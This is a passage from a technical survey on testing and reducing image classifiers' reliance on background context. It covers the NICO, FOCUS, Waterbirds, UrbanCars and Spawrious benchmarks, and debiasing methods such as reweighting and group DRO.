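| Dog | grass, water, cage, eating, beach, lying, running | home, street, snow |
| Cat | snow, home, street, walking, river, cage, eating | water, grass, tree |
| Bear | forest, black, brown, eating grass, water, lying, snow | ground, tree, white |

The three contexts held out for dogs are the three most common for cats. Grass and water, the two most common contexts for dogs, are held out for cats. A classifier that relies on context will therefore tend to label the test dogs as cats and some of the test cats as dogs.

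Wang and colleagues create the tail by numbering a class's training contexts from w = 0 to w = 6 and keeping a fraction 0.02^(w/6) of the available images in each. If every context had 100 images, the seven would keep 100, 52, 27, 14, 7, 4 and 2. The dominant ratio would be about 5.6, close to the 5:1 that He and colleagues used, although the other contexts in He and colleagues' test were all equally common. Because the ratio can be the same for a steep tail and a flat one, a description of a test should give the number of images in every cell.

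Wang and colleagues also tried to give each animal a different most common context, and in the table all ten are different. This makes the context a strong clue to the class. Under the same assumption of 100 images per context, the training set would have 100 cats on snow, 14 sheep, 14 monkeys, 4 horses, 2 bears and 2 cows. About three-quarters of the animals on snow would be cats, and none would be dogs. The street is an even stronger clue, because cats are the only animals labelled with it in training. The dogs, horses and elephants in the street are all in the test set.

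Held-out contexts differ in whether any other animal has them in training. Checking all 30 against the full table gives the following division.

| Class | Occurs in training with another class | Occurs in training with no class |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | at home, in street, on snow | none |
| Cat | in water, on grass | on tree |
| Bear | on ground | on tree, white |
| Sheep | aside people, in water | at sunset |
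| Bird | in water, in cage | on shoulder |
| Rat | lying, on snow, running | none |
| Horse | at home, in river, in street | none |
| Elephant | in street, lying, on snow | none |
| Cow | at home, aside people | spotted |
| Monkey | in cage, on beach | climbing |

The 23 combinations in the middle column are unseen combinations, and the seven in the last column are new contexts, at least according to their labels. Wang and colleagues call all 30 "zero-shot", a common term for cases with no training examples. Separating the two groups helps in interpreting errors, because a classifier may call a dog in the street a cat if it has seen only cats there, but it has no such reason to misclassify a sheep at sunset.

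The test set mixes these conditions with familiar ones. Each of the ten animals has 50 test images for each of its seven training contexts and 100 for each of its three held-out contexts, for a total of 6,500 images. Of these, 54% show combinations from the training set, 35% show unseen combinations and 11% show new contexts. Classifiers with different accuracy on held-out contexts can therefore have the same overall accuracy. A classifier with 60% accuracy on familiar combinations and 25% on held-out ones would score 44% overall, as would one with 50% and 37%. Wang and colleagues compare frequent with rare contexts, but their rare group includes four training contexts as well as the three held-out ones, so their comparison does not separate the unseen combinations either.

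It helps to count the photographs before rebuilding the split, because NICO's 2019 tables list only 50 of cats in water and 50 of cats on trees, too few for 100 test images of each. Wang and colleagues may have used a later version, since He and colleagues planned to keep adding photographs. Two experiments on "the NICO split" could therefore use different images, in which case their scores would not be directly comparable.

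### Duplicates and overlapping labels

A held-out combination of class and context is absent from training only if none of its photographs were included under another label. For example, a picture of a dog running through snow may turn up in searches for both "dog running" and "dog on snow". If one copy goes into training and the other into the test, the classifier may recognise the test copy from memory. He and colleagues describe checking each image's class and context, but not searching for duplicates. Wang and colleagues report no overlap between their training and test images, but don't explain how they looked for copies.

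The safest time to check for duplicates is before dividing the photographs, and the check should compare images across contexts as well as within them. Identical files are easy to find automatically. Resized or cropped copies are harder to find, but a tester can compare the images' features in a pretrained network and inspect the closest pairs by eye. Photographs from the same shoot should go on the same side of the split, because two pictures of the same dog taken on the same afternoon are nearly duplicates.

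Wrong context labels cause a similar problem. Suppose none of the 300 dogs in a training set is labelled "on snow", but 2% of them are mislabelled and are actually standing on snow. The training set then contains six dogs on snow, so the combination is rare rather than unseen. The tester should therefore check every training photograph of a dog for snow, whatever its label, with the help of a scene classifier if there are many.

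Correct labels can hide the same thing, because 13 of the 33 context labels for NICO's animals, such as "white", "spotted", "lying" and "running", describe the animal's colour or activity rather than a place. In Wang and colleagues' split, such labels account for 26 of the 70 combinations in training. Some of the training dogs are labelled "eating", "lying" or "running", and any of them may be on snow. A dog lying on snow fits two labels, but each NICO photograph is filed under only one. The improvements that He and colleagues plan for the collection include "orthogonal contexts", which vary independently of each other.

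Some labels also overlap in meaning. Cats in water are held out, but the training set includes cats in a river. It also includes many birds on branches, although no training animal is labelled "on tree". Bears are the only animals labelled "white", but many sheep and cats are white too. The last column of the table above may therefore contain contexts that the classifier has seen, which is another reason to inspect photographs as well as labels.

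Labels for colour and activity also test a different ability. The training bears have labels such as "black" and "brown", and the held-out white ones may be polar bears, so the test partly measures whether the classifier recognises another species. "Climbing" changes a monkey's outline and may hide part of its body. A debiasing method that suppresses backgrounds has no obvious way to help with either problem, and should not be judged a failure for it. Reporting these contexts separately from places is more informative. A new collection can do better by giving each photograph separate labels for place, activity and colour, so that a search for dogs on snow also finds those lying down.

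### NICO++ and the 2022 challenge

NICO++ is missing far fewer combinations of class and context than NICO. Zhang and colleagues chose ten *common* contexts, including water, grass, autumn and dim light, and collected photographs of all 80 classes in each. Most of these contexts have at least 200 images per class. A tester can leave almost any combination out of training and still have photographs of it for the test. Each class also has ten *unique* contexts of its own, mostly with at least 50 images.

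The same photographs can test different things, depending on how researchers divide them. In what Zhang and colleagues call the classic setting, a classifier trains on six common contexts and is tested on the other four. The division is the same for every class, so if water is a test context, no training image of any class has the label "water".

In the "random" setting, each class has its own split of contexts between training and test. Two common contexts dominate the class's training images, twelve other contexts contribute 50 images each, and the remaining six go into the test. If a common context is held out for dogs, some of the other 79 classes will almost certainly have it in training, so only the combination of dogs with that context is unseen. A unique context appears with only one class, so if it is held out, the context itself is new to the classifier. On average, 10 of every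 18 test contexts will be unique, so this setting, too, mixes unseen combinations with new contexts.

The "compositional" setting tests unseen combinations of class and context, but it leaves out the most misleading ones. Zhang and colleagues reserve four contexts for training and choose each class's two dominant contexts from these, so no dominant context appears in the test. If snow dominated the cat images, for example, the test would contain no dogs on snow. A network with ordinary training scored 74.19% in the random setting and 78.01% in the compositional one. Some of this difference comes from the photographs, since a network trained on images from the test distribution also did slightly worse in the random setting (84.60% against 86.18%). But the gap between the two networks was also larger in the random setting, at 10.4 points compared with 8.2, as we would expect if misleading contexts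 add to the difficulty.

The NICO Challenge, a 2022 contest, had two tracks. *Bag of Tricks for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the first, which had 60 classes, 88,866 training images, a public test set of 13,907 images and a private one of 35,920. All the classes shared the same contexts, the training images had context labels, and the test contexts did not appear in training. In the second track, Lv and colleagues explain, each training context belonged to a single class, some classes may have had only one context, and contestants received no context labels.

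| Test | What it holds out | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| NICO++, classic | Whole contexts, for all classes | New contexts |
| NICO++, random | Six contexts for each class | Unseen combinations and new contexts |
| NICO++, compositional | Four contexts for each class, none of them dominant for any class | Unseen combinations and new contexts, without the most misleading cases |
| Challenge, first track | Whole contexts, for all classes | New contexts |
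| Challenge, second track | Each training context occurs with one class only | Depends on the test contexts |

A high score in the first track is evidence that a classifier can handle new contexts, but it does not show that the classifier can recognise a dog on snow after seeing only cats on snow. The second track's training set lacks many such combinations, because each context appears with only one class. The test included these missing combinations only if it paired classes with each other's training contexts rather than with new ones, and neither team's account lists the test contexts.

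The contest also shows why a test needs images that nobody uses for tuning. The winning entry in the first track scored 88.16% on the public test and 75.65% on the private one, and the entry by Lv and colleagues fell from 87.86% to 74.68%. Chen and colleagues used public test scores to choose which kinds of image distortion to add in training. The private photographs may also have been harder, so the drop does not measure the effect of tuning alone. The organisers barred contestants from using outside data or pretrained networks. This kept the held-out contexts unfamiliar, since a pretrained network's training may already have included many photographs of dogs on snow.

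### Searching for uncommon settings

In the tests so far, the tester controls the training data. Two other tests are meant for existing classifiers, or for training sets that nobody designed around context. For *FOCUS*, Kattakinda and Feizi (2022) searched the web for ten familiar classes in particular settings, such as "car in rain" and "ship on grass", and kept about 21,000 of the roughly 37,000 images they collected. Madras and Zemel picked out unusual photographs from COCO rather than collecting new ones.

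FOCUS gives each photograph separate labels for time of day, weather and location, and allows several locations for one image. A car on a snowy street can be labelled both "snow" and "street", which avoids the filing problem in NICO. Two paid workers labelled each batch of 25 images, and Kattakinda and Feizi used the answers of whichever worker did better on two images per batch that already had known labels. Two images give only a coarse check of a worker's accuracy. Requiring agreement between annotators, as NICO++ does, is stricter but discards more images.

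Kattakinda and Feizi class a setting as uncommon mainly when their collection has few images of it. They also count planes on water as uncommon, despite having 296 images of them, because ImageNet's two aeroplane classes cover airliners and warplanes, which are rarely found on water. Night, rain, snowfall and fog count as uncommon too. They concede that the choice of locations is subjective and support it by measuring how unusual the images' features are for a network trained on ImageNet. This is modest evidence for separating common settings from uncommon ones, because the share of dog images flagged as unusual ranges only from 26% in streets to 33% in water.

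Eight networks, all trained on large image collections, were less accurate on FOCUS images with at least one uncommon attribute than on those with none. The gap ranged from 21.6 points for CLIP to 29.8 for a ResNet, an older and widely used design. Uncommon weather lowered accuracy by 17 to 23 points, uncommon locations by 15 to 20 and night by 0 to 12. Rain and fog also make objects harder to see, so the figures for weather do not measure reliance on context alone. The scoring also adds some errors, because only 226 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels correspond to a FOCUS class and any other answer counts as wrong, even if it correctly names something else in the photograph.

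FOCUS cannot separate rare combinations from unseen ones, because its counts describe its own photographs and not the ones the networks were trained on. Kattakinda and Feizi trained classifiers to label the settings in ImageNet, and these agreed with human annotators on 71% to 75% of a sample of 5,000 images, depending on the attribute. That is accurate enough to show that ImageNet has few images of bad weather or darkness, but not to establish that a particular combination is absent.

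With COCO, the training images are available, so Madras and Zemel can work out which contexts are usual for each class. Their test asks whether a given object is present in an image. For an object Y and a possible cue C, they calculate

A(C, Y) = average of (area of C − area of Y) over the training images that contain Y,

with areas as shares of the image. C counts as a cue if the result exceeds 0.05. If grass covers 40% of the average cow photograph and cows cover 15%, the result is 0.25 and grass is a cue for cows. A *hard positive* is a photograph of a cow in which every cue is missing or small. A *hard negative* has a large area of some cue, such as grass, but no cow. Hard negatives test for false alarms, which a set of cows in strange places would miss.

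Madras and Zemel's second criterion compares whole scenes. Each COCO image has five captions, which a language model converts into a list of numbers representing their meaning. A cow photograph is a hard positive if its captions are unlike the average for cow photographs in training, and an image without a cow is a hard negative if its captions are close to that average. They set the threshold so that both criteria select the same number of images and can be compared fairly.

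"Hard" does not always mean unusual. By the first criterion, 1,539 of the 2,585 test images with cars are hard positives, as are 944 of the 1,463 with bowls. A majority of cars cannot really be out of context in any ordinary sense. The name fits kites better, with 55 of 451. Madras and Zemel also started with 171 kinds of object and background and kept the 12 for which an ordinary network's loss rose most on hard examples, provided there were at least 50 hard images of each type. This makes the test demanding, but the average failure on these 12 will exaggerate the failure on a typical object.

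Hard positives also occur in the training images, so this tests rare contexts rather than unseen ones. A tester can make the test stricter by removing the training images that meet the same criterion, an option in Madras and Zemel's general framework. The remaining training photographs of cows would then all contain a substantial area of grass or another cue. Because this also reduces the number of cow photographs, the network should be compared with one trained after removing the same number of cow photographs at random.

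## Building a test from composite and generated images

A test built from photographs can include only the combinations of object and context that people happen to photograph. A tester who pastes a cut-out dog onto snow, or asks an image generator for a dog on snow, can produce as many images of any combination as the test needs. The tester can also put the same dog on different backgrounds, which real photographs rarely allow, to separate the effect of the context from differences between dogs. However, composite and generated images can differ from photographs in ways that also affect the classifier.

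### Waterbirds, with rare and with unseen combinations

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds from two existing collections. The birds come from CUB, a set of bird photographs with a pixel-level outline of every bird, and the backgrounds come from Places, a set of photographs of scenes. The construction has five steps:

1. Label seabirds, such as albatrosses and gulls, and waterfowl, such as mallards and grebes, as "waterbird", and all other species as "landbird".
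2. Cut each bird out along its outline.
3. Paste it onto water (ocean or natural lake) or land (bamboo forest or broadleaf forest).
4. For training, give 95% of each class its usual background and 5% the other one.
5. For validation and testing, give half of each class each background.

CUB has far more landbirds than waterbirds, so the four training groups differ greatly in size. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) gives their shares of the training set.

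| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 73% | 4% |
| Waterbird | 1% | 22% |

Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by about 60 to 1 on land, while waterbirds outnumber landbirds by only about 6 to 1 on water. Land is therefore the more misleading background, and waterbirds on land are usually the worst group. With ordinary training, a ResNet-50 averaged 97.3% accuracy but scored 60.0% in its worst group. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) lists 642 waterbirds on land in the test set, enough to measure a score near 60% to within about 4 points.

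Average accuracies are not always comparable, because Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training set, whereas *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) weights the four groups equally. A classifier that scores 99% on both usual combinations and 60% on both unusual ones would average 97% by the first method and 79.5% by the second.

The balanced validation set also makes the test easier than most real tasks. Researchers can use its 133 waterbirds on land to choose settings, while the training set contains only 56. Sagawa and colleagues wanted a stable comparison between methods and warn that tuning would be noisier on a validation set as skewed as the training data.

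All four combinations of bird type and background occur in the standard Waterbirds training set, so the benchmark tests rare combinations rather than unseen ones. *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification* (Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) also uses Waterbirds-100%, a version in which every training waterbird is on water and every training landbird is on land. Training then covers only two of the four combinations, and the test includes both missing ones.

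Removing the last few unusual images changes the problem, because a method that could give extra weight to 56 images now has none to weight. The training set also no longer shows whether the label refers to the bird or the background. A rule based only on context made some training errors in the earlier grid of dogs and cats, where both animals stood in water, but it makes none in Waterbirds-100%. Petryk and colleagues demonstrated the ambiguity by keeping the training images and relabelling the validation and test images by background. An ordinary network scored 86.75% on this task, with the groups weighted equally. They point out that, without further information about the task, the result depends on which signal is easier to learn.

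A method that brings in outside information can therefore help more here. Petryk and colleagues used phrases such as "a photo of a bird" to direct a network's attention to the bird. Its worst-group accuracy exceeded the next best method's by 15 points on Waterbirds-100%, but by less than 3 points on the standard version.

A network can score low on unseen combinations even when it has learned to recognise the object. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on a similar dataset with no unusual combinations. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%, below the 50% expected from guessing. When they removed the backgrounds from the test images, it rose to about 94%, which shows that the network could recognise the birds but the background had more influence on its predictions.

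### UrbanCars and its two misleading cues

Real images often contain several misleading cues, and a method that suppresses one may leave the others. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) built UrbanCars to test for this. Each image shows a car in the centre, a scene behind it and a second object on the right. The classifier must label the car "urban" (types such as sedans and hatchbacks) or "country" (types such as trucks and vans). The scene may be, for example, an alley or a forest road, and the second object a fire hydrant or a cow.

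The 2023 supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* describes how the researchers used a segmentation network to cut the cars out of an existing collection and discarded any cut-out that included a person. They also discarded backgrounds in which the network found people, cars or any of the second objects, since these would have added uncontrolled cues. They then resized the cut-outs so that the side of the car's bounding square was 50% of the image's side and the second object's was 25%.

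Each cue matches the car's class in 95% of training images, independently of the other cue. The counts below are based on 4,000 training images per class. The accuracies are for ordinary training and are calculated from the published gaps.

| Background | Second object | Training images per class | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Usual | 3,610 | 99% |
| Unusual | Usual | 190 | 82% |
| Usual | Unusual | 190 | 86% |
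| Unusual | Unusual | 10 | 28% |

Every combination has some training images, so the hardest ones are rare but not unseen. Two unusual cues together reduce accuracy by much more than the sum of their separate effects, because their effects on the odds multiply. Suppose a car's shape favours the correct class by 10 to 1, and each cue multiplies the odds by 19 if it is usual and divides them by 19 if it is unusual. One usual and one unusual cue cancel, leaving the odds at 10 to 1. Two unusual cues reduce the odds to 10 ÷ 361, or about 36 to 1 against the correct class.

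If a debiasing method removes the influence of the background, a usual background can no longer compensate for an unusual second object. The odds for a car pictured with such an object then drop from 10:1 to 10:19, and the classifier gets it wrong. Li and colleagues observed this pattern when they gave a method labels for the background only. The loss of accuracy on unusual backgrounds shrank from 14.6 points to 4.2, but the loss on unusual objects grew from 11.3 to 26.9. They named the problem after Whac-A-Mole, the arcade game in which another mole pops up whenever the player hits one. A test that varied only the background would have shown only the improvement.

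Alavi (2026) proves in *Peel, Don't Whack* that, for a simple linear model, removing more cues never lowers worst-group accuracy, although it can lower accuracy in particular groups. The experiment is consistent with this, since the accuracy loss when both cues were unusual shrank from 68.5 points to 56.5. Worst-group accuracy alone would therefore not have shown the new errors, so a tester should report accuracy for every group.

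Because each UrbanCars image consists of separate layers, a tester can also change one cue at a time. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) describes pairs of images with the same car, pose, size and second object, but different backgrounds. Other pairs differ only in whether the second object is present, which is possible because the builder still has the background behind it.

### Spawrious and many-to-many links

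In Waterbirds, each class has one usual background. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) built *Spawrious* to test this setup as well as cases where a group of classes shares a group of backgrounds. The dataset contains 152,064 images of four dog breeds against six backgrounds. They generated the images with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, using prompts that varied the dog's fur, pose, location and time of day. A second model captioned each image, and they kept only those whose captions contained important keywords, such as "dog".

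In the *one-to-one* splits, each breed has its own main background, plus a few images on a background that all the breeds share. The main background accounts for 97% of a breed's images in one training environment and 87% in the other, which suggests that background is not a reliable guide to breed. In the test, each breed appears on a single background that it never had in training. In the Easy and Hard splits, this is another breed's main background, so it is misleading. The Medium split follows the same pattern except for corgis, which are tested on snow. No breed has that background in training, so the corgis test a new context.

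In the *many-to-many* splits, two breeds share two backgrounds in training and the other two breeds share two others. The test swaps the pairs. The split that Lynch and colleagues call M2M-Hard looks like this:

| Breed | Beach | Snow | Mountain | Desert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | Training | Training | Test, unseen | Test, unseen |
| Dachshund | Training | Training | Test, unseen | Test, unseen |
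| Labrador | Test, unseen | Test, unseen | Training | Training |
| Corgi | Test, unseen | Test, unseen | Training | Training |

All eight test combinations are unseen, since every background occurs in training with the other two breeds. Coverage is 8 of 16 combinations. A network could use the background to narrow the answer to two breeds, but it would still have to learn something about the dogs' appearance to choose between them. This rule would classify every training image correctly and every test image incorrectly. Each pair of breeds is also perfectly linked to its backgrounds in both training environments, so the network lacks the clue that the one-to-one splits provide, where the proportions change between environments.

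Lynch and colleagues tested ordinary training and five other methods on a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives their 2023 accuracies on four of the six splits, where guessing would score 25%.

| Method | What it adds to ordinary training | One-to-one, Hard | M2M-Easy | M2M-Medium | M2M-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Nothing | 71.3% | 83.8% | 53.1% | 58.7% |
| GroupDRO | Minimises the loss of the worst group | 77.0% | 80.0% | 61.0% | 60.9% |
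| IRM | Penalises features whose best classifier differs between environments | 74.9% | 76.2% | 67.8% | 60.9% |
| CORAL | Penalises differences in the features' means and covariances | 79.7% | 81.3% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| CausIRL | Penalises a distance between mixtures of features from different environments | 80.4% | 85.8% | 63.2% | 68.9% |
| MMD-AAE | Penalises differences between feature distributions, using an autoencoder | 72.7% | 80.6% | 59.4% | 54.4% |

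No method reached 70% on M2M-Hard, although all scored 98–99% on new images of the training combinations. M2M-Medium was at least as difficult, with a best score of 67.8%. Unequal class sizes cannot explain the errors, because every breed has the same number of images. The errors also suggest that the networks relied on context. In the hard one-to-one split, networks with ordinary training most often mistook dachshunds for Labradors. The test dachshunds were on snow, the main background of the training Labradors.

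The comparison with ERM is less reliable. Lynch and colleagues chose the splits partly by how well ERM did on them, which may make ERM look worse than it would on random splits. They also tuned the methods on images from the training combinations, which is stricter than the balanced validation in Waterbirds. ImageNet includes many dog breeds, so pretraining may have included the test combinations that the Spawrious training set leaves out. *UnLearning from Experience* has since tested a newer method on Spawrious, so the 2023 scores are not an upper limit for current methods.

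Lynch and colleagues illustrate M2M-Hard with a test image of a bulldog on snow, but their list of splits puts bulldogs on snow in the M2M-Hard training set. The illustration fits the list's M2M-Easy split, so anyone who repeats the test should check the combinations in the image files.

### ObjectCompose and regenerated backgrounds

Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues (2024), in *ObjectCompose*, start with a real photograph, keep the object and generate a new background around it. One model finds the object's outline from its class name, and another writes a caption for the scene. An *inpainting* model, which fills in chosen parts of an image, then receives the photograph, the outline and a text description of the background. It starts from random noise outside the object and removes the noise in 20 steps. At each step it makes two estimates of the noise, one with the text and one without, and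 combines them:

estimate used = estimate without text + 7.5 × (estimate with text − estimate without text).

The multiplier makes the background follow the text more closely. The text can describe a different scene, a colour or a texture. Malik and colleagues also created *adversarial* backgrounds by adjusting the model's internal representations of the image and the text to increase a classifier's loss.

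They began with about 30,000 ImageNet photographs that a group of classifiers usually labelled correctly. They removed those without a clear boundary between object and background, such as a tent with a mountain behind it for the class "mountain tent", and then those with poor outlines, which left 5,505 images from 582 classes. Compared with a baseline method, their ordinary background changes lowered classifiers' performance by 13.64% on average, and the adversarial ones lowered it by 68.71%. The larger figure comes from backgrounds designed to cause errors, so it is a poor guide to ordinary use. The choice of photographs also affects the size of the drop, because classifiers already did well on the originals and almost any alteration could only lower their scores.

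A tester can measure how much editing alone lowers accuracy by regenerating each background from its original caption. If accuracy on dog images falls by 5 points with the original caption and by 15 with "snow", about 10 points come from the change of scene. Like FOCUS, ObjectCompose tests classifiers that are already trained, so it cannot distinguish combinations of object and background that were rare in the training data from those that were absent.

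### Faults in the images and how to check for them

A cut-out may carry traces of its original background. If a gull keeps a thin blue border from the sea, a classifier can use the border to recognise a waterbird even on land. A tester can check for this by blanking out everything except a narrow band around each object and training a network on the bands. If the network predicts the class well above chance, the edges or the outlines reveal the class. Blurring the edges and repeating the test helps to show which, since the outline's overall shape remains. Edges cause another problem when the training images are photographs and the test images are composites, because the classifier may fail on any pasted object. The same-class control from ImageNet-9 addresses this, because every image in it has been through the same editing.

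Scale and light can also be wrong. In UrbanCars, a fire hydrant's bounding square is half as wide as the car's, and a van is no longer than a hatchback, so the classifier cannot use size to tell vans from hatchbacks. Because the sizes are the same in every group, they cannot explain the gaps between groups, but a classifier trained on images of real roads might behave differently. A tester can vary the size, position and brightness of the pasted object and see whether the gap between contexts persists. It is also useful to ask people to name the objects, as Gairola and colleagues did.

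Image generators can change the object as well as its surroundings. Malik and colleagues found that an earlier method, which edited images by changing words in the prompt, often changed the whole scene and distorted the object. They outline the object to prevent this, but an inpainting model might still extend an animal beyond its outline or alter fine detail. Comparing the pixels inside the outline before and after editing will reveal changes within the object. A person also needs to check the area outside the outline for extra legs or a second animal.

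Spawrious has no original photograph for comparison, and the keyword "dog" does not confirm the breed. If the generator draws corgis badly on snow, a classifier's low score on those images will look like reliance on context. The high accuracy on training combinations is some reassurance, because in the many-to-many splits a network has to distinguish two breeds on the same background. But some generated bulldogs could still look like Labradors, so someone who knows the breeds should check a sample from every combination of breed and background.

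Alavi recommends a similar audit of any automatic filter. A person checks a random sample of the accepted images and calculates an upper limit on the filter's error rate. If a sample of 100 images contains no errors, the true rate is probably below 3%. In a test, a 3% error rate shifts the score by at most 3 points, but errors can do more harm if the images are also used for training. In one of Alavi's simulations, a single altered object among 1,000 otherwise perfect training examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero. The simulation used a linear model without regularisation, the usual safeguard against fitting every example exactly. Adding regularisation made the model more tolerant of errors.

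Results from a test with few classes are hard to generalise, and checking individual images cannot fix that. Waterbirds and UrbanCars have two classes each, and Spawrious has four. The choice of combinations can also matter as much as the choice of method. CORAL scored between 65.2% and 89.7% on the six Spawrious splits, although all six used the same breeds and generator. A tester should therefore hold out several sets of combinations, report the range of scores, and repeat the comparison on a dataset with more classes, such as NICO++.

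### Composites and photographs compared

The approaches differ in what the tester can control, how closely the images resemble real scenes, and where the work lies.

| Type of test | Control | Realism | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs labelled by context, as in NICO++ | Only combinations that people photograph, with different objects in each context | Real objects in real scenes | Searching and screening |
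| Pasted composites, as in Waterbirds and UrbanCars | Any combination, with the same object in every context | Real objects and scenes, but edges, scale and light may not match | Outlines for the objects |
| Fully generated images, as in Spawrious | Any combination the generator can draw | Coherent scenes, but uncertain detail in the object | Computing and label checks |
| Regenerated backgrounds, as in ObjectCompose | Any background that text can describe, around the same object | Real object in a generated scene | Computing and strict screening |

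Pasted composites are the easiest way to fill a large grid if outlines already exist, as they did for CUB. Copyright can still complicate sharing them. Li and colleagues released the code that builds UrbanCars instead of the finished images because the makers of Places do not own the rights to its photographs.

Composites are best for finding the cause of an error, but how often it will occur in use is best estimated from photographs. A tester who relies mainly on composites should therefore also collect photographs of the same unseen combinations. Four hundred are enough to measure accuracy to within about 5 percentage points. If a debiasing method raises accuracy on images of dogs pasted onto snow but not on photographs of dogs on snow, the classifier may have adapted to pasted images while still using snow as evidence against "dog".

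## Debiasing with context labels

If every training photograph has a context label as well as a class label, the person training the classifier can count the images in each combination and treat the rare combinations differently. Four well-known methods do this to reduce a classifier's reliance on context. They use the context labels only in training, so the finished classifier needs only the photograph. All four can raise accuracy on rare combinations, such as the ten dogs in water in the earlier table, but they help much less with dogs on snow, which the table lacks.

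### Reweighting and resampling

Reweighting multiplies the loss on each image by a weight, which is larger for images from small cells. With n images in m filled cells, and n_g of them in cell g, the usual weight is

w_g = n ÷ (m × n_g),

and training minimises the weighted average loss

(1/n) Σᵢ w_g(i) ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where g(i) is the cell of image i.

The table of dogs and cats has 220 images in four filled cells. A cell of 100 images therefore gets a weight of 220 ÷ (4 × 100) = 0.55, and a cell of 10 gets 5.5.

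| Cell | Images | Weight per image | Share of total, unweighted | Share of total, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on grass | 100 | 0.55 | 45.5% | 25% |
| Cat on snow | 100 | 0.55 | 45.5% | 25% |
| Dog in water | 10 | 5.5 | 4.5% | 25% |
| Cat in water | 10 | 5.5 | 4.5% | 25% |
| Dog on snow | 0 | None | 0% | 0% |
| Cat on grass | 0 | None | 0% | 0% |

The water images now carry half the total weight, up from about 9%. This raises the training error of a classifier that guesses at random on these images and gets the rest right from about 5% to 25%, so learning to tell the animals apart reduces the loss far more. But the grass images still all show dogs, and the snow images still all show cats. A classifier that uses the background on grass and snow, and the animal in water, makes no training errors with or without the weights.

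A simple model shows how much the weights can help in classifying a dog on snow. Suppose the score for "dog" is the sum of two features, each multiplied by a coefficient that starts at zero. The animal feature is +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat. The ground feature is +1 for grass, −1 for snow and 0 for water. At the start, the gap between prediction and label is 0.5 for every image. The first training step therefore raises the animal coefficient in proportion to 220 × 0.5 = 110, with or without weights. It raises the ground coefficient in proportion to 100 without weights and 55 with them. The weights roughly halve the growth of the ground coefficient, but no image lowers it.

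Whether a dog on snow is classified correctly then depends on how strong the ground feature is. If its values are ±1.2 instead of ±1, its contribution to the score grows by a factor of 1.44, to 144 without weights and 79 with them. The animal contributes 110, so the weights change the answer from "cat" to "dog". If the values are ±2, the ground contributes 400 without weights and 220 with them, and the answer is "cat" either way. Reweighting can therefore improve accuracy on an unseen combination, but the effect is indirect and not guaranteed.

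Resampling has the same aim but changes how often each image appears in training. Every filled cell is equally likely to supply the next image, so in 220 draws each dog in water appears 5.5 times on average. Sagawa and colleagues used resampling on Waterbirds, where the equivalent weight for each of the 56 waterbirds on land is about 21. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63.7% with ordinary training to 88.0%, while average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 95.1%.

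Giving images more weight does not make them more varied. If all ten dogs in water are Labradors, weighting them more heavily still gives the classifier no examples of terriers in water. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) makes the general point that a minority group may be too small to represent the population it comes from. A large network can also memorise the ten images, after which their loss is close to zero and multiplying it by 5.5 changes little. Sagawa and colleagues cite experiments by Byrd and Lipton in which weighting had little effect on neural networks without regularisation.

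### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Reweighting fixes the weights in advance from the size of each cell. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) adjusts them during training according to which cell currently has the highest loss. Its objective is

minimise over f: max over groups g of (average loss of f on the training images in g).

Sagawa and colleagues train the network as follows:

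1. Give every group the same share q_g of the total weight.
2. Draw a group at random, take an image from it and compute the loss.
3. Multiply that group's share by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size, and rescale all the shares to add up to 1.
4. Update the network with the gradient of the loss, multiplied by q_g.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Suppose the loss is 1.0 in both water cells and 0.1 on grass and snow. With η set to 1 to make the change easy to see, one update for each group raises the share of each water cell from 25% to about 36% and lowers the share of each of the other two to about 14%. If dogs in water later become easy and cats in water stay hard, the weight shifts to the cats, whereas fixed weights would stay the same. On a text task that Sagawa and colleagues also tried, fixed weights overemphasised one rare group and gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, compared with 66.4%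 for ordinary training and 77.7% for group DRO.

Group DRO also needs strong regularisation, because a network that fits every training image has almost no loss in any group. With standard settings on Waterbirds, a network trained this way classified all the training images correctly but only 76.9% of the worst test group. Sagawa and colleagues then raised the penalty on large network weights from 0.0001 to 1, which prevented a perfect fit. Worst-group accuracy rose to 84.6% with group DRO but fell to 21.3% with ordinary training, which fitted the larger groups at the expense of the smallest once it could no longer fit every image.

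Even then, accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. To account for this gap, they added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training images in the group and C is a constant that the user tunes. The term is about three times as large for a group of ten images as for a group of a hundred. This raised worst-group accuracy to 90.5%, and a wider search over settings gave 91.4%, compared with 88.0% for resampling.

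None of this helps when a cell has no training images. The average loss over zero images is undefined (0 ÷ 0), so the maximum has to leave that cell out. Sagawa and colleagues describe group DRO as protection against any mixture of the training groups, but no mixture of the four filled cells contains a dog on snow. The classifier that uses the ground when it is grass or snow has zero loss in all four cells, so it is already optimal under this objective.

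The standard version of Waterbirds has training images for all four groups, so the gains on it are evidence only about rare combinations. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) treats absent groups as an extreme case, which it calls "perfect spurious correlation".

### Invariant risk minimisation and REx

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) aims to train a network whose features have the same best classifier in every environment. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) motivates it with photographs of cows and camels. In one environment, 80% of the cows stand in green pastures, and in another, from a different country, 90% do. The link between pasture and cow is strong in both environments but varies in strength, while the link between a cow's shape and its label should stay the same.

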